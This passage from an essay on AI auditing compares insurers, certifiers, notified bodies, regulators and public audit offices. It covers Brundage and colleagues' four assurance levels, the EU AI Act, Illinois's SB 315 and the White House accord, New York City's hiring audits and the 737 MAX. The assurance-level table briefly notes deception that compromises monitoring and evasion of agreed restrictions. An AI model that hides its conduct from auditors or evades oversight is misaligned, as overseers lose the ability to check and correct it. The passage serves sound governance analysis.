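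| Insurers | By contract, as a condition of cover | Claims and losses, with little data on AI so far | Can refuse or withdraw cover | Premiums |
| Accident investigators | By law, after accidents in some sectors | Reconstructing failures | None; they recommend changes | Taxes |

Sector regulators come closest to having everything an auditor needs, but they struggle to match the salaries that AI developers pay. The institutions that know most about advanced models mostly get access by invitation and have no power to halt a system. The work therefore has to be divided among several institutions.

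### Who suits which task

Internal auditors are well suited to checks that must be repeated often and require detailed knowledge of the business, such as matching the invoice agent's payments with the bank statements every month. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider internal audit too dependent on the company for outsiders to rely on it alone. An outside auditor can still save time by using the internal auditors' results and repeating a sample of their checks.

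Private certifiers check how a company manages its AI, including whether it has a procedure for assessing risks and whether staff follow it. They certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets out what certifiers must be able to do before they issue these certificates. The checks are narrower than the certificates may suggest, and a company could hold a valid one while its invoice agent was wrongly paying credit notes. The certificate is most useful to a customer who wants to know whether a supplier is well organised.

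Notified bodies are organisations that EU governments designate to check products before sale. They are well suited to auditing a product with a narrow purpose and infrequent changes, such as software that screens photographs of the retina. They are much less suited to auditing an agent that each customer connects to different tools, because many of the risks arise after the sale.

Government AI institutes and specialist evaluators should search for hidden behaviour, since few others have the skills, but they depend on developers for access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes developers as engaging outside assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". In practice, the developer decides when assessors come and how much they can examine. The Forum also lists three jobs for them: confirming the developer's own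 tests, testing the model by other methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. Supplying expertise is not auditing, and an evaluator who helped to design a developer's tests should not later audit them.

Public audit offices can examine government agencies that would not have volunteered. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using, and only three met all of its basic requirements. An agency may find it hard to ignore a critical report to parliament, though the audit office can't switch a system off.

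Insurers can set conditions for private companies that no AI law covers. A firm that insures the invoice agent's owner against payment fraud can insist on a payment limit that the bank enforces and on a phone call before any change to a supplier's account number. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help most with the everyday risks of using AI systems. They report that some insurers are moving to exclude harm from AI while others have started to offer special policies. But an insurer cares about losses it may have to pay for. If the agent ignores a valid invoice and a small supplier can't pay its staff as a result, the insurer has no reason to look into it if the supplier never makes a claim.

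A legal right of access matters most for accident investigators, because they arrive after the harm, when companies have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. AI in general has no equivalent of aviation's accident investigators. The outsiders who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face had OpenAI's agreement, but the next company may refuse.

Only regulators can set the tolerable rate of serious errors or order a system to stop.

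### A proposal for auditing the leading developers

Brundage and colleagues propose regular outside audits of frontier AI developers, meaning those whose models are at most about a year behind the best. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that would gain business from the proposal because they evaluate AI systems or insure against AI risks.

The audits would cover the whole company rather than one model. An auditor can be right about the part of a company that they examined and still be wrong about its overall risk, and the paper describes four ways this can happen:

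- The auditor examines the best-known product, while staff use a riskier internal version with wider permissions.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or an instruction after the audit.
- Several components are safe separately but cause harm together.
- The public product is well protected, but a thief can copy the model from a poorly guarded server.

To avoid these mistakes, the auditor would look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and what the hardware is used for, and how the company makes safety decisions. Computing records matter because a training run that nobody mentioned to the auditor still uses a lot of hardware.

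How much confidence a reader can have in the result depends on how deep the auditor went. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Typical audit | What the auditor might conclude | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system, mostly by querying it from outside | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
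| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with some internal information about the models, company documents and staff interviews | The company's own tests can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
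| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including inspections of hardware | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Methods of evasion that the designers had not thought of |

At the two lower levels, an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but is unlikely to find fraud. AAL-1 relies so heavily on the company's own statements that it would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

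When the paper came out in January 2026, AAL-1 was feasible and evaluators had run early pilots. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets. That date has passed, but that doesn't mean any auditor can now deliver it. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies.

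Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. A company like Google could easily afford these sums, but a company that wants to check its invoice agent could not justify the cost of even an AAL-1 audit.

### Who would audit the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues also want an organisation to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. Enron had been paying Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen had a lot to lose by objecting and was sometimes checking arrangements it had helped to design.

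A non-profit body could set standards for AI auditors, accredit them, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. A government would approve the body's standards, but the body could pay more than a government agency and so compete for experts. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether they reach the same conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint the body's board, with many members from outside AI and auditing, so that it is harder for one government or the industry to control it.

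The American model has a mixed record. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023. Inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so the figure overstates the problem across all audits, but it was recorded more than twenty years after the reform. Without the inspections, though, nobody outside the firms would know about the deficiencies. Inspecting AI audits would be harder. The Frontier Model Forum notes that there are no technical standards for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models and that few organisations can carry out rigorous assessments. An overseer that started now would have to write many of its standards while inspecting the first audits.

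### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, but the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, usually does this itself:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Software for hiring, credit scoring or deciding on public benefits | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies official European standards; otherwise a notified body |
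| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law for that product specifies, which for much medical software is a notified body |
| An agent that pays suppliers' invoices | Nobody |

Most of the official standards don't exist yet, so providers of biometric systems could not currently use the first option. The EU has postponed all these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

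Under this division, a provider selling something like MiDAS, Michigan's fraud system, to a European agency would have to document its risks, test it and declare that it complied, because software that reclaims public benefits is on the Act's high-risk list. No outsider would have to examine it first. Regulators could inspect it later and order its withdrawal, but in Michigan the false findings went on for almost two years.

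There are serious arguments for self-assessment. EU product law has long combined a manufacturer's own declaration with legal liability and spot checks, and Brundage and colleagues give it as an example of how the two can work together. Sending every hiring tool to a notified body would create long queues, and notified bodies have little experience with such software. But the arrangement depends on regulators actually carrying out the spot checks.

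Under a voluntary EU code of practice, developers should bring in independent outside evaluators for the most capable general-purpose models, unless an exception applies, such as when they can't find a qualified one.

### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois has gone further than any other US state in requiring AI audits. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Similar laws in California and New York lack this requirement (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Some duties under the Illinois act, including disclosure to the state and protection for whistleblowers, begin in 2027, while the duty to have a safety framework begins with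 the audits in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The framework must cover catastrophic risks, how the developer reduces them, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The act also has rules on what the auditor may see and what the developer must publish. Since each developer writes its own framework, an auditor could confirm full compliance with a weak one. Brundage and colleagues argue that any audit is worth little if it only verifies a trivial claim, so auditors should also compare the company with the best practice in its industry.

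The White House accord has earlier deadlines but no legal force. President Trump and executives from six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding. He was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

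*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026. They will have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

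The order is odd because the auditors arrive a month before the standards they would audit against. They may be able to influence the standards, which could be useful, but they should not end up auditing against rules they wrote. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories used to. Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

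### The companies that use the systems

The Illinois law and the accord both concern developers. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) stresses that the Illinois law applies only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, not to every company that uses AI. An audit under either could confirm that a model is unlikely to help someone build a weapon, but it would not cover whether a particular company's agent can exceed €5,000, whether anyone responds to the alarm, or how suppliers get their money back. The EU gives organisations that use high-risk systems some duties, such as following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system and keeping its logs, but it doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor.

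Some existing audits already reach these organisations. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, point out that Japan had no compulsory audit for AI as such, but that if a company uses AI to prepare its accounts, its financial auditors have to check the controls around the AI when the amounts are material. The invoice agent's owner may therefore already have an auditor with a legal right to see the agent's records. But that auditor checks whether the accounts are right. A duplicate payment of €4,800 is too small to matter in a large company's accounts, and a supplier's distress does not appear in them.

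Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, counts 3,611 uses of AI reported by US federal agencies, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government is cutting its expert staff. Caputo proposes that courts defer to an agency's decisions if it has audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Agencies would also keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions, and an update that in effect changed a rule would need the same procedure as changing the rule. This would give agencies a strong reason to get audits, and one audit could support thousands of decisions. However, judges would have to tell a good audit from a poor one, which is hardly easier than understanding the system. Deference would be safer if an overseer had inspected the auditor first.

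For ordinary companies, the most practical arrangement may be the one that payroll firms use. An outside auditor examines the payroll firm and lists in the report the controls that each customer must operate for the report's conclusions to hold. The vendor of an invoice agent could likewise pay for one audit of the model, the filters and the vendor's process for releasing updates. If that audit cost $500,000 and the vendor had 500 customers, the cost would be $1,000 per customer. Each customer's own auditor would then have to check only the payment ceiling, the permissions, the supplier list and the people who respond to alarms.

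### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, a New York City law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the percentage of a group that the tool selects by the percentage for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, a common warning line in American discrimination cases.

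In a 2024 study led by a team at Cornell University, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these summaries. They found 18 audits, or about 5%, and only 13 of the notices that applicants should receive. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

The other 373 employers may not have been breaking the law, since it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and some employers may have no such tool. But each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or has nothing to audit. The ICO found that employers often fail to notice when software makes their decisions, which suggests that many would judge their own case wrongly, even in good faith.

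The New York State Comptroller, a public auditor with a legal right to the city's records, published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The agency relied on complaints and had received two in about two years. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the agency.

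The violations are potential, not proven, and the results count against a system that let employers avoid bias audits, not against the audits themselves. Lawmakers could address this by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such tool. Filing nothing would then be a violation that anyone could see, and filing a false statement would be riskier than filing nothing is now. The Illinois law should have less of this problem, because few AI developers earn over $500 million and most of them are well known. If lawmakers extend audits to the thousands of companies that use AI agents, they will face New York's problem on a larger scale.

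### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, even though aviation has one of the strictest safety systems of any industry. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS contained no AI, but it acted without a command from the pilots, so it was an automating system in the sense used here.

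The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Boeing was certifying 96% of its own work by 2018. Brundage and colleagues give the same figure as a share of the aircraft's parts. They cite an internal survey in which 39% of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from managers and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

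Incomplete information was a problem as well as pressure. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one step from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA engineers who dealt with the safety assessment learned of this only after the first crash. Boeing had told different parts of the FAA different things, so hardly anyone there could tell how much MCAS had changed.

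Defenders of delegation have strong arguments. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year to do all the certification work itself. Commercial flying had become extremely safe under delegation, and an official committee concluded in January 2020 that the certification process was sound and should keep delegation. Congress kept it but limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

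These replies justify delegating routine checks, since a government engineer doesn't need to test every seat belt. They are less convincing for a new program that can override the pilot, which a regulator should examine itself. They also make the EU's approach to hiring and benefits software look lenient. Boeing's representatives had a legal duty to the FAA and worked under its supervision, but when a provider assesses its own software, nobody inside the company has an equivalent role.

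The change to MCAS is probably the part of the story most likely to recur with AI agents. Raising the invoice agent's limit from €5,000 to €20,000 would increase its power by about as much, and might take one line in a settings file. An outside auditor would learn of it only if the company had to report such changes or the auditor could read the setting directly.
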